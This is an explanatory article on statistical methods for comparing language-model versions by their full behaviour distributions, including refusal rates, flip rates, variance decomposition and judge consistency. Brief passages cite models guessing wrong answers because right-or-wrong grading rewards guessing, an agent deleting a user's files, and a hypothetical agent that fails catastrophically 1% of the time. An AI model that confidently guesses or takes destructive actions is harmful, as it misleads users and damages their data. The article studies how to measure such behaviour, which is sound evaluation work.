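# Evaluating AI models by the distribution of their behaviour rather than by average scores

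## What an average score leaves out

Evaluating a language model by the distribution of its behaviour means recording the full range of answers it gives and how often it gives each one. Most published evaluations instead test models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts, and reduce each model's answers to one average, such as the percentage correct. An average makes models easy to rank, but language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Developers also revise their models often, and two versions with the same average can answer quite differently. Someone deciding whether to replace the baseline version with a new one needs to know how the new version's answers will differ.

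### How a benchmark score is made

In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, a dataset supplies the prompts, with expected answers or grading guidance. A "solver" puts each prompt to the model and collects the output. A scorer turns the output into a number or a label, and may be an answer key, a classifier, a person or a second language model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" for one attempt at one task, and recommends several trials of each task because outputs vary between runs.

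A behaviour score is the number that a scorer gives to one answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes A(x) for the score of model A on question x, which is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one but can be any real number. The published figure is the mean over N questions, (1/N) Σ A(xᵢ). When prompts are repeated, the evaluation tool Inspect averages the scores for each prompt and then averages across prompts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations*. By default, lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first score for each prompt, according to its *scoring and metrics* documentation.

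An average score summarises a distribution, which *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) defines as follows. A model M answers a random prompt X, and a scoring function B gives the answer a score between 0 and 1. The score B(X, M(X)) is therefore random, and its distribution depends on the model, the prompt set and the scorer.

The scores from all prompts together form a pooled distribution. Running one prompt many times gives a per-prompt distribution, and the pooled distribution is the average of all the per-prompt ones. The mean, the spread of the scores and the share of answers that score zero are each a single number computed from the pool. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks for *Beyond One Output*, and found that they cared about the typical output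 but also about the spread, the places where outputs diverge and the outliers. One researcher complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another.

### Two versions that both average 0.725

Suppose that an assistant's answers fall into four kinds. A direct answer scores 1, a hedged answer 0.5, a clarifying question 0.5 and a refusal 0. The two versions give them in these shares:

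| Kind of answer | Score | Baseline version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Hedged answer | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| **Average score** | | **0.725** | **0.725** | **0** |

The baseline average (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.075) and the new average (0.60 + 0.05 + 0.075) are both 0.725, even though refusals have tripled. Two thirds of the hedged answers were replaced, half by direct answers, which score half a point more, and half by refusals, which score half a point less, so the total did not change.

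Many other combinations of shares would give the same average, because four shares that add up to 1 can still vary in two independent ways once the average is fixed. An average of 0.725 is compatible with any refusal rate from zero (45% direct answers, the rest hedges or questions) to 27.5% (all the rest direct answers). The standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.29 to 0.37 in this example, but it is also a single number, and other changes in the shares would not affect it.

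A more general approach is to measure how far apart the two sets of shares are. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)| = ½ (0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.20

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. A value of 0.20 means that one answer in five would have to change kind to turn the baseline mix into the new one. The distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions give to any group of answers. Here the hedged answers alone produce that gap, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. The distance does not show the direction of a change, so it would also be 0.20 if refusals had dropped from 15% to 5%.

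KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how poorly one distribution stands in for another. For each kind of answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its baseline share and its new share, and then average these logarithms with the baseline shares as weights:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a)/Q(a)] = −0.0912 + 0.3296 + 0 − 0.0549 ≈ 0.183 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence can be read as a measure of evidence. Ten answers drawn from the baseline carry on average 1.83 nats, or odds of about six to one that they came from the baseline rather than the new version. Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence is asymmetric, and from the new version to the baseline it is 0.164 nats. From the baseline to the new version, it would be infinite if the new version never refused, because a single refusal from the baseline would then rule out the new version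 as the source.

Both calculations treat the shares as known. In practice, an evaluator estimates them from a sample, and samples from two identical versions nearly always differ a little.

### The same pool, different prompts

Pooling results across items loses information that no distance between the pooled distributions can recover. Suppose one version of a model solves every item 70% of the time, while another always solves the same 70% of items and never solves the rest. Both average 0.70, and their pooled distributions are identical, with seven ones for every three zeros, so the total variation distance between them is zero. But a user would quickly notice the difference. In five independent attempts at an item picked at random, the first version has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of solving it at least once and a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of solving it every time. For the second version, both chances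 are 70%.

Anthropic calls the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. These are equal when k = 1. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called outcome consistency, which separates the two versions directly. It is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the success rate on one task. The version with inconsistent results on every item scores 0.16, and the one with consistent results on every item scores 1.

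This rests on the law of total variance, an identity that Wang applies to evaluations. The total variance of the scores equals the variance in expected scores between questions plus the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Both versions have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. All of it lies between repeated answers in the wavering version and between questions in the other.

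Real systems fall in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran recorded benchmark tasks and, for Sonnet, one of the agents it examined, found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. A little over a fifth of the variation therefore depended on which run was saved. Recorded successes tended to score lower when rerun and recorded failures higher, as you would expect from chance alone. The average across all tasks moved by at most 0.03, so someone who saw only that figure would have thought the agents were consistent.

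Sources of variation between prompts include subject matter and wording. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly models perform across the subdomains of 19 benchmarks and found large differences. Where performance was uneven, the aggregate score was more likely to overstate how broadly competent a model was. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write several versions of each test question, kept those that other models judged equivalent, and recorded the share of wordings that each tested model answered correctly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rates for Qwen-3 8B were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6%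 for the same wording.

Their data include a close real counterpart to the two 70% versions. Meta released Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, in 2024. The two models' average success across wordings on the general-knowledge test MMLU differs by no more than 0.1 points. But Llama 3.1 scores 10.0 points lower than Llama 3 when a model must answer a question correctly in all five wordings, and 9.3 points higher when one correct answer is enough.

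Among 118 pairs of models with averages within two points of each other, Faghih and colleagues found that 53% swapped places between the lenient criterion and the strict one. That figure can make the reversals seem larger than they were, because in most of these pairs at least one of the two gaps was small. In only 11 pairs did one model lead by more than two points on the lenient criterion and the other by more than two points on the strict one. Both gaps were statistically significant in 8 of those 11.

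*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports much larger gaps. One model's reported score of 93.4% falls to 38.2% if every phrasing must succeed and rises to 99.2% if any one will do. The average gap between the strict and lenient scores, across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, is 74.7 points. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because each additional phrasing can only lower the strict score and raise the lenient one. The gap therefore depends on how many phrasings the researchers tried, which makes gaps from different studies hard to compare.

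An update can also improve a model's results on some questions and worsen them on others. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.0 points. For 25% of the questions, the models answered correctly in more wordings than before, and for 32%, in fewer. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, these changes appear as flips, which are questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

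### What the scorer does not register

Suppose next that a third version matches the baseline except that it gives 15% hedged answers instead of 30%, and 30% clarifying questions instead of 15%. Both kinds of answer score 0.5, so the average and the entire distribution of scores stay the same. If the swap happens evenly across prompts, they also stay the same for each prompt. But a customer who gets a question instead of a hedged answer would certainly see a change, and the total variation distance between the two distributions of answer kinds is 0.15.

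Standard tools merge different kinds of result in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for Inspect labels wrong answers and missing answers separately, with the second label covering empty outputs and detected refusals. But both count as 0.0 by default, and the default averaging over repeats removes these labels before any metric is calculated. An evaluator who wants the refusal rate has to set this up beforehand.

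OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much this can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the company compared two of its models of that year:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy but is wrong nearly three times as often. The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.51, while accuracy, the score most leaderboards would print, differs by two points. The accompanying research paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), points out that guessing is always the better strategy under right-or-wrong grading, because abstaining earns no points. The vast majority of the popular evaluations it surveys grade this way.

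Separate labels solve the problem only for differences that somebody foresaw. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as the same failure. The scorer can also be wrong about what counts as success. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Partly because of such problems, the UK AI Security Institute now analyses the transcripts of its evaluations alongside the pass rates. Software bugs, for instance, can stop an agent from completing a task that it is able to solve.

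### When the average is enough

The average is enough when the decision depends only on the expected score and the scorer captures what matters. A firm that sells ten thousand answers, each worth its score, earns the same from either version in the four-kinds example. These conditions can easily fail. If a refusal drives customers away and should count as −1, the baseline is worth 0.675 per answer and the new version 0.575.

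The expected score is also not enough to judge a model when its answers feed into one another. Faghih and colleagues suggest judging a model by its chance of succeeding at least once where a person or a test suite checks each output and it is easy to try again, and by its chance of succeeding repeatedly where errors may pass unnoticed into a later step.

The average works well for coarse comparisons. In the same study, accuracy on the original wording and average success over all wordings ranked the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed were content with automatic metrics, for example when they wanted to improve a model's general accuracy without a particular application in mind. A shift in behaviour also often moves the average. When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned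 a Llama 3 model on unrelated tasks, its average toxicity rose along with the distance between the old and new score distributions, so an auditor who watched only the average would also have had a warning.

Relying on an average score is hardest to justify when a rare failure does great damage. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1% would still average well.

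## Collecting answers so that two versions can be compared

To compare two versions by their distributions, an evaluator needs a file with one row per answer. Each row records the prompt, the version, the settings, the full text and the score. The evaluator chooses the prompts, the number of prompts, the number of answers to collect for each, the sampling settings, the provider and the scorer. The prompts and the number of answers determine how precise the comparison can be. The settings, provider and scorer have to be the same for both versions, because otherwise a difference may come from something other than the model.

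### Which prompts

The prompts should resemble the requests the model will face in use, and a benchmark may be a poor substitute for these. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results on different prompts of one benchmark are correlated, partly because some prompts are similar in meaning, and that accounting for this correlation can change the ranking of models. A thousand prompts made by filling each of a hundred templates in ten ways may give an evaluator little more information than a hundred prompts, one from each template.

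What the average is meant to estimate also matters. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes two quantities in AI 800-3, which NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) summarises. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A firm with a fixed list of requests that must keep working after an update wants to measure accuracy on that list, as with benchmark accuracy. Most people who replace a model want generalised accuracy, since their users will ask other questions.

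### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) treats a benchmark as a two-stage sample. Each prompt has its own probability of a right answer, drawn from some unknown distribution, and each answer is then right or wrong with that probability. Both stages add error to the average. Let σ_B² and σ_W² stand for the two parts of the total variance described earlier, between prompts and between repeated answers. With n prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the overall mean is

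Var(mean) = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nm)

Collecting more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term, so it doesn't correct for a sample of prompts that happens to be easy.

The variances reported earlier for the Sonnet agent were 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. If an evaluator collects 1,000 answers, one to each of 1,000 prompts, the variance of the mean is 0.143/1,000 + 0.040/1,000 = 0.000183, which gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If the evaluator instead collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts, the variance is 0.143/100 + 0.040/1,000 = 0.00147, and the standard error is 3.8 points. With ten answers per prompt, it would take about 800 prompts, or 8,000 answers, to match the precision of 1,000 prompts answered once each.

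This calculation is for generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the first term disappears and the standard error is 0.6 points in both designs. Evaluators often compute error bars as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. NIST finds that this is valid for generalised accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. In its results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST also analysed results from 22 AI models with generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

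### The same prompts for both versions

Suppose an evaluator tests two versions on two prompts, many times each, and records how often they refuse:

| Prompt | Baseline version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the safe dose of a common painkiller | 10% | 90% |
| Asks for a stranger's home address | 90% | 10% |
| **Both prompts pooled** | **50%** | **50%** |

The new version is much worse on both prompts, with a total variation distance of 0.8 from the old version on each. The changes cancel when the answers are pooled, so the distance between the pooled distributions is zero. The pooled distance can never exceed the average of the per-prompt distances, and it is smaller whenever an answer becomes more common on one prompt and less common on another. Saving the prompt with each answer keeps both comparisons possible, because answers pooled without their prompts can't be separated later.

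Using different prompts for the two versions can also make behaviour appear to shift when it hasn't. If 70% of the requests were about the painkiller and 30% about the address, the baseline would refuse 34% of them, but with equal numbers of each, the same model would refuse 50%. Logs from a live service have this problem because users' requests change from week to week.

Another reason to use the same prompts is precision. Two similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other on each question, much of the variation in difficulty drops out. For a paired comparison, the variance of the difference in means is

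Var(difference) = σ_D²/n + (σ_W² of baseline + σ_W² of new version)/(nm)

where σ_D² is the variance between prompts in how much the expected score changed. If an update typically moves a prompt's success rate by ten points up or down, σ_D² is about 0.01, far below the 0.143 for the scores themselves. With the Sonnet figures for both versions and 1,000 answers from each, the standard errors in percentage points are:

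| Design | Mean of one version | Difference, separate prompts | Difference, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts × 1 answer | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 prompts × 10 answers | 3.8 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

Pairing therefore makes repeated answers much less wasteful. If prompts cost nothing, one answer to each is still the most precise way to compare means. But somebody usually has to write and check each prompt. The most economical number of answers is

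m = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of a repeat) × (within-prompt variance / between-prompt variance)]

If a prompt costs as much as 50 answers, this gives about four answers per prompt to estimate one version's mean, and about 14 per prompt from each version to estimate the paired difference.

Real evaluations show similar gains. Wang calls the error from variation among repeated answers "prediction noise" and the error from the choice of questions "data noise". On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves about half the problems must differ from another by 11 points for the gap to be significant if the analysis ignores pairing. Pairing alone reduces this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

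Averaging helps most when the two models are closely related. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. After pairing, the data noise was about a sixth of the prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Successive versions of one model may well have similarly low data noise, although an update that changes behaviour on many prompts in different directions would have more.

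### What only repeated answers can show

With one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, an evaluator can estimate the total variance but not how much of it comes from differences between prompts and how much from variation among answers to the same prompt. Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate both. The average within-prompt variance is half the share of prompts on which the two answers disagree, so if they disagree on 8% of prompts, the variance is 0.04. A small pilot with two answers per prompt can therefore provide the estimates needed to plan the full collection.

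In an example NIST gives from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", the models' results on the penguin task were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. An evaluator who collected only one answer per question could not have seen this difference.

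Studying one prompt's distribution takes many more answers. If both versions succeed about half the time on a prompt, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points with ten answers from each version, and 7 points with a hundred. A sensible plan is to collect one or two answers to many prompts, then many answers to the few prompts that matter most. If the evaluator picks those few because the versions seemed to differ on them, the second comparison should use only the new answers, since some of the apparent differences will have been due to chance.

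*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarising such data from a table with a row for each question and a column for each attempt, where an entry can be a category such as a refusal or a partly correct answer. The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior assumption. The simplest prior amounts to adding one imaginary answer of each category. If ten answers to a prompt contain six direct answers, one hedged answer, one clarifying question and two refusals, the estimated shares are 7/14, 2/14, 2/14 and 3/14. The evaluator chooses weights that turn these shares into a score, and a formula gives the score's standard error. With this prior the method ranks models exactly as the plain average does, so its advantages are that it keeps the categories and gives an error estimate that works with few attempts. That estimate covers only the variation between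 repeated answers to the given questions, so it is suited to reporting accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

The same work shows that a stable ranking can take many attempts. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the order of eleven models settled after 44.2 attempts per question on average, compared with 69.5 for the best version of pass@k. On AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, the order had not reliably settled after 80. The comparison is weaker evidence against pass@k than it appears, because Hariri and colleagues treated the ranking by average over all 80 attempts as the true one, and pass@k measures something else.

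Confirming a small difference takes many attempts. In a simulation with 30 questions and two artificial models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts per question ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, and reaching 95% took about 199 attempts per question. Hariri and colleagues suggest that results from an older version could serve as the prior for a newer one. In their simulations, this improved rankings when the new version had few attempts, but a prior built from 16 old attempts made rankings worse once there was more new data. Such a prior also pulls the new version's estimates towards the baseline, which is a further reason for caution when looking for changes.

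### When repeats vary more than expected

The variance formula assumes that repeated answers to a prompt are independent. If they are, the number of successes in m attempts follows a binomial distribution, with variance mp(1 − p) for a success rate p. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026) that repeated evaluations often vary more than this (overdispersion), especially evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

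They modelled results on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. Their starting point was a Rasch model, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty and derives the success rate from the two. They then let the success rate itself vary around that value, which turns the binomial distribution into a Beta-Binomial one. A concentration parameter κ controls the extra variation, and in the usual form of the model the variance becomes

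mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)/(κ + 1)]

If κ is 9 and m is 10, the variance is 1.9 times the binomial value, and ten answers give about as much information as five independent ones. The Beta-Binomial model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. That error would do the most harm when comparing two agents with similar scores.

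The UK AI Security Institute also found that a Beta-Binomial model fitted agents' results on the benchmark GAIA better than a binomial one. Neither result establishes that repeated attempts influence one another or share a common cause. A Rasch model does not account for an agent being unusually good at particular tasks, so these strengths would also appear as extra variation, and success rates on GAIA were clustered at two extremes. But answers collected in the same hour may share a common cause, such as a fault at the provider. Spreading the repeats over several runs and alternating requests between the two versions guards against this with little extra effort.

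### Settings, provider and scaffold

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 the model nearly always takes the most probable next word, and higher values make less probable words more likely. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the default settings that four popular software libraries use for GPQA-Diamond. For models accessed over the internet, EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to 0, two others use 0.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss code uses 1.0. The libraries also word their instructions differently. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when the implementation stayed the same.

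Setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise, but it also removes most of the distribution that the evaluator wants to study, and Wang notes that it changes the mean. Answers can still differ between runs. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists other sources of variation, including the unpredictable order in which parallel systems carry out their steps and differences in floating-point arithmetic. A fixed random seed works only for exactly the same model, so it cannot equalise the effect of chance across two versions.

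The best temperature is usually the one users will get. Epoch AI runs its evaluations at each model's default temperature. If the default changed between versions, an evaluator should run one comparison with identical settings, to isolate the change in the model, and another with each version as it is sold, to see what users will experience.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, needs the same care. OpenAI's simple-evals library sets it according to the model and gives reasoning models none, so comparing an ordinary model with a reasoning model under these defaults changes both the model and the system prompt. Limits on answer length can also affect the versions unequally. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a proper evaluation on GPQA-Diamond, and some providers allow fewer. If a new version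 produces longer reasoning than the baseline, the same limit will cut off more of its answers.

The company that hosts a model can matter more than any of these settings. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, when Epoch AI tested the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA-Diamond through 15 providers, accuracy ranged from around 80% at some to below 40% at others. Much of the gap arose because some providers rejected requests over rate limits or returned empty or truncated responses, rather than because their answers were worse. Epoch AI counted errors as failures after three retries, which it does not do in its published evaluations. One provider did not receive the reasoning-effort setting correctly, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three levels.

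Hosting providers may run the same model at different numerical precisions. The software developer Simon Willison observed in August 2025 that even knowing the precision may not be enough to predict how a hosted model will perform. Evaluators should therefore run both versions through the same provider and interface. They should also record errors separately from wrong answers.

For agents, differences can also come from the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that if the scaffold contributes variance, a model's estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. Using the same scaffold for both versions ensures that a difference comes from changing the model, but the size of the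 difference may change with another scaffold.

### One scorer for all the answers

When a second model acts as the judge, an update to the judge can look like a change in the model under test. Suppose the baseline refuses 5% of requests, and the judge correctly labels 90% of refusals but mislabels 2% of other answers as refusals. The measured refusal rate is then 6.4%. A new judge that correctly labels 98% of refusals but mislabels 5% of other answers would raise the measured rate to 9.7% on the same answers.

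The evaluator should save every answer in full and score both sets with one fixed version of the judge, in mixed order and with the model version hidden. If the judge changes later, the evaluator should score the old answers again. A fixed judge can still make more mistakes on one model version's style of answer than on the other's, so people should check a sample from each. Some benchmarks also use a second model to simulate a user. Epoch AI reports that the choice of this model, like the choice of judge, can affect the score considerably, so it must stay fixed too.

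### Why a model's own estimate cannot replace sampling

Sampling requires prompting a model many times, while asking it how its answers are distributed takes only one prompt. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a related shortcut for getting models to reproduce how human populations behave in economic games and answer personality surveys. They either prompted each model repeatedly and collected the answers into a distribution, or asked it to state the whole distribution in a single reply. They compared the results with the human data using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

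The two methods ranked the 17 models differently, with a correlation of only 0.51 between the rankings. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when asked to state it than when sampled. For first moves in the economic games, on a scale from 0 to 100, Claude Opus 5's distance from the human distribution was 26.7 when sampled and 8.85 when asked directly. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, ranked second when sampled and last when asked. In a separate test of random sampling, *UnpredictaBench* (2026) found that some models capture the rough shape of a target distribution but produce only a narrow set of outputs when asked to draw from it.

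In both studies, models tried to imitate a distribution, and neither study asked them to predict their own ordinary answers. But both show that a model can describe a distribution reasonably well and still generate a different one. Users receive the generated answers, so an evaluator has to collect those.

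## Comparing scores and right-or-wrong answers

Once both versions' answers have scores, an evaluator can compare the two lists of scores. Graded scores, such as toxicity from 0 to 1 or quality from 1 to 10, can spread out or bunch together while their average stays the same. The average of right-or-wrong scores determines their spread, so an evaluator who wants to know more than the average has to look at which items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

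### Graded scores

The cumulative distribution function F(t) gives the share of answers that score t or less. Quantiles give the same information in reverse. The tenth percentile, for example, is the lowest score t at which F(t) reaches 10%. In the earlier example of two versions that both average 0.725, the tenth percentile drops from 0.5 to 0, because refusals rise from 5% to 15% of answers.

Suppose a baseline version scores 7 out of 10 on each of its ten answers. New version A scores 6 on five answers and 8 on the other five, while new version B scores 4 on five and 10 on the other five.

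| | Baseline | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tenth percentile | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Ninetieth percentile | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Total variation distance from baseline | – | 1 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein distance from baseline | – | 1 | 3 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two versions' values of F(t) at any score t. At t = 6, half of version A's answers score 6 or less and none of the baseline's do, so the gap is 0.5. Version B has the same gap, although its scores moved three times as far. Total variation distance is also the same for A and B. It is 1 because neither version shares any score with the baseline.

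The Wasserstein distance depends on how far the scores move. For single numbers, it is easy to compute by sorting both lists of scores, pairing them in order from lowest to highest, and averaging the gaps within the pairs.

W = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

Pairing ten 7s with five 4s and five 10s gives ten gaps of 3, so the distance is 3. If the lists have different lengths, the distance is the area between the two curves of F(t). For version B, the curves differ by 0.5 between t = 4 and t = 10, so the area is also 3.

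Whether the wider spread is an improvement depends on the use. A new version stochastically dominates the baseline if its F(t) is never higher and is somewhere lower. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then prefer the new version, however much they value each extra point. Neither version dominates here, because B has more answers at 4 or below but also more above 7. The baseline does meet a weaker condition, second-order dominance, because the area under its curve up to any given score is never larger than B's and is sometimes smaller. Anyone for whom each extra point is worth less than the one before should therefore prefer the ten 7s. But somebody who generates two independent drafts and keeps the better one might well choose version B, which has a 75% chance of producing at least one 10.

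The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference between the means, and the two are equal when one version dominates. A distance well above the difference in means shows that gains and losses have cancelled out in the means. Version B's distance of 3 consists of 1.5 points of gains and 1.5 points of losses per answer. The calculation assumes that a step from 4 to 5 matters as much as a step from 9 to 10, which is doubtful for many judges' ratings. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and first-order dominance depend only on the order of the scores.

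Sorting the scores also discards which prompt each score came from, so opposite changes cancel, as they do in any pooled comparison. If an update to version B swapped its 4s and 10s, every prompt's score would change by 6 points, but the distance between the old and new scores would be zero. The average absolute change per prompt would reveal the swap, although with one answer per prompt, some of that change will be due to chance.

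### Which items changed

When every score is 0 or 1, accuracy determines the entire pooled distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the Wasserstein distance and the total variation distance all equal the difference in accuracy, so any further information has to come from the results on individual items.

Suppose that both versions answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
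|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Both versions are 80% accurate, but 120 items, or 12%, flipped between right and wrong. With those accuracies, the flip rate could have been anything from 0% to 40%.

In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed a test for tables like this one. If accuracy has not changed, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With b losses and c gains, his statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The statistic is zero here because losses and gains are equal, and it would also be zero with only one of each. The test measures only a change in accuracy, so a null result doesn't mean that the versions behave alike. With 80 losses and 40 gains, the flip rate would still be 12%, but accuracy would fall by 4 points and the statistic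 would be 13.3.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to detect only declines. The p-value is the exact probability of at least b losses in b + c fair coin tosses, which is about 0.54 for 60 losses in 120 tosses and 0.0002 for 80. In one example, a compressed Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.79 points of accuracy across several benchmarks. The test gave a p-value of about 0.00002, whereas an analysis that ignored the pairing could have missed the decline.

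If accuracy has not changed, the standard error of the difference is √(flip rate/N), or 1.1 points in the 12% example. Items on which the versions agree therefore contribute nothing to the test. Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip, and they cut the benchmark MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the items that flipped. This saves money but raises the flip rate and changes the accuracy, so neither figure can be compared with results on the full benchmark.

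Flips also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) gives an example from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. On one question, one model chose option C at two numerical precisions and option A at another. The correct option was D, so neither accuracy nor the number of flips would change.

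### Subtracting the flips that chance produces

If a model version solves each item 70% of the time and an evaluator runs it twice, 42% of items (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) will flip between right and wrong. A flip rate between two versions therefore means little until the evaluator knows how many flips would occur from rerunning the same version.

For sampling noise there is an exact correction. Let p be the baseline's success rate on an item and q the new version's. If the answers are independent, the chance of a flip is

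p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

On each question, the flip rate between two versions equals the average of their same-version flip rates plus the squared change in the success rate. A same-version flip rate is how often two runs of one version give different results. An evaluator can therefore run each version twice and subtract the average same-version flip rate from the flip rate between versions. The difference estimates the mean squared change in success rates.

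Suppose that each version in the 12% example flips on 8% of items between its own two runs, the rate implied by the within-task variance of 0.040 reported earlier for the Sonnet agent. The excess is then 12% − 8% = 4%, or 0.04. This could mean that 4% of the items went from always right to always wrong or the reverse, or that every item's success rate moved by 20 percentage points (0.2² = 0.04). Collecting more answers to each item would distinguish these cases. If each version's own flip rate were 12%, there would be no evidence of change.

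The correction has to be specific to each model. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of the same fourteen models produced an overall flip rate of 5.37%, but individual models ranged from no flips for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs can't show whether a high rate comes from the model or from a temporary problem at the service that hosted it.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the noise, partly because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the batch effect disappears at particular input sizes. Someone who happened to test sequences of 512 tokens could measure no randomness, so anyone who publishes a flip rate should also report the sequence length and batch size.

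### What compression changes

Compressed models are a useful test case for these methods. Developers save memory through quantization, which means storing a model's weights at lower precision, typically 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. The compressed model is meant to reproduce the original as closely as possible, so any change in behaviour is unintended.

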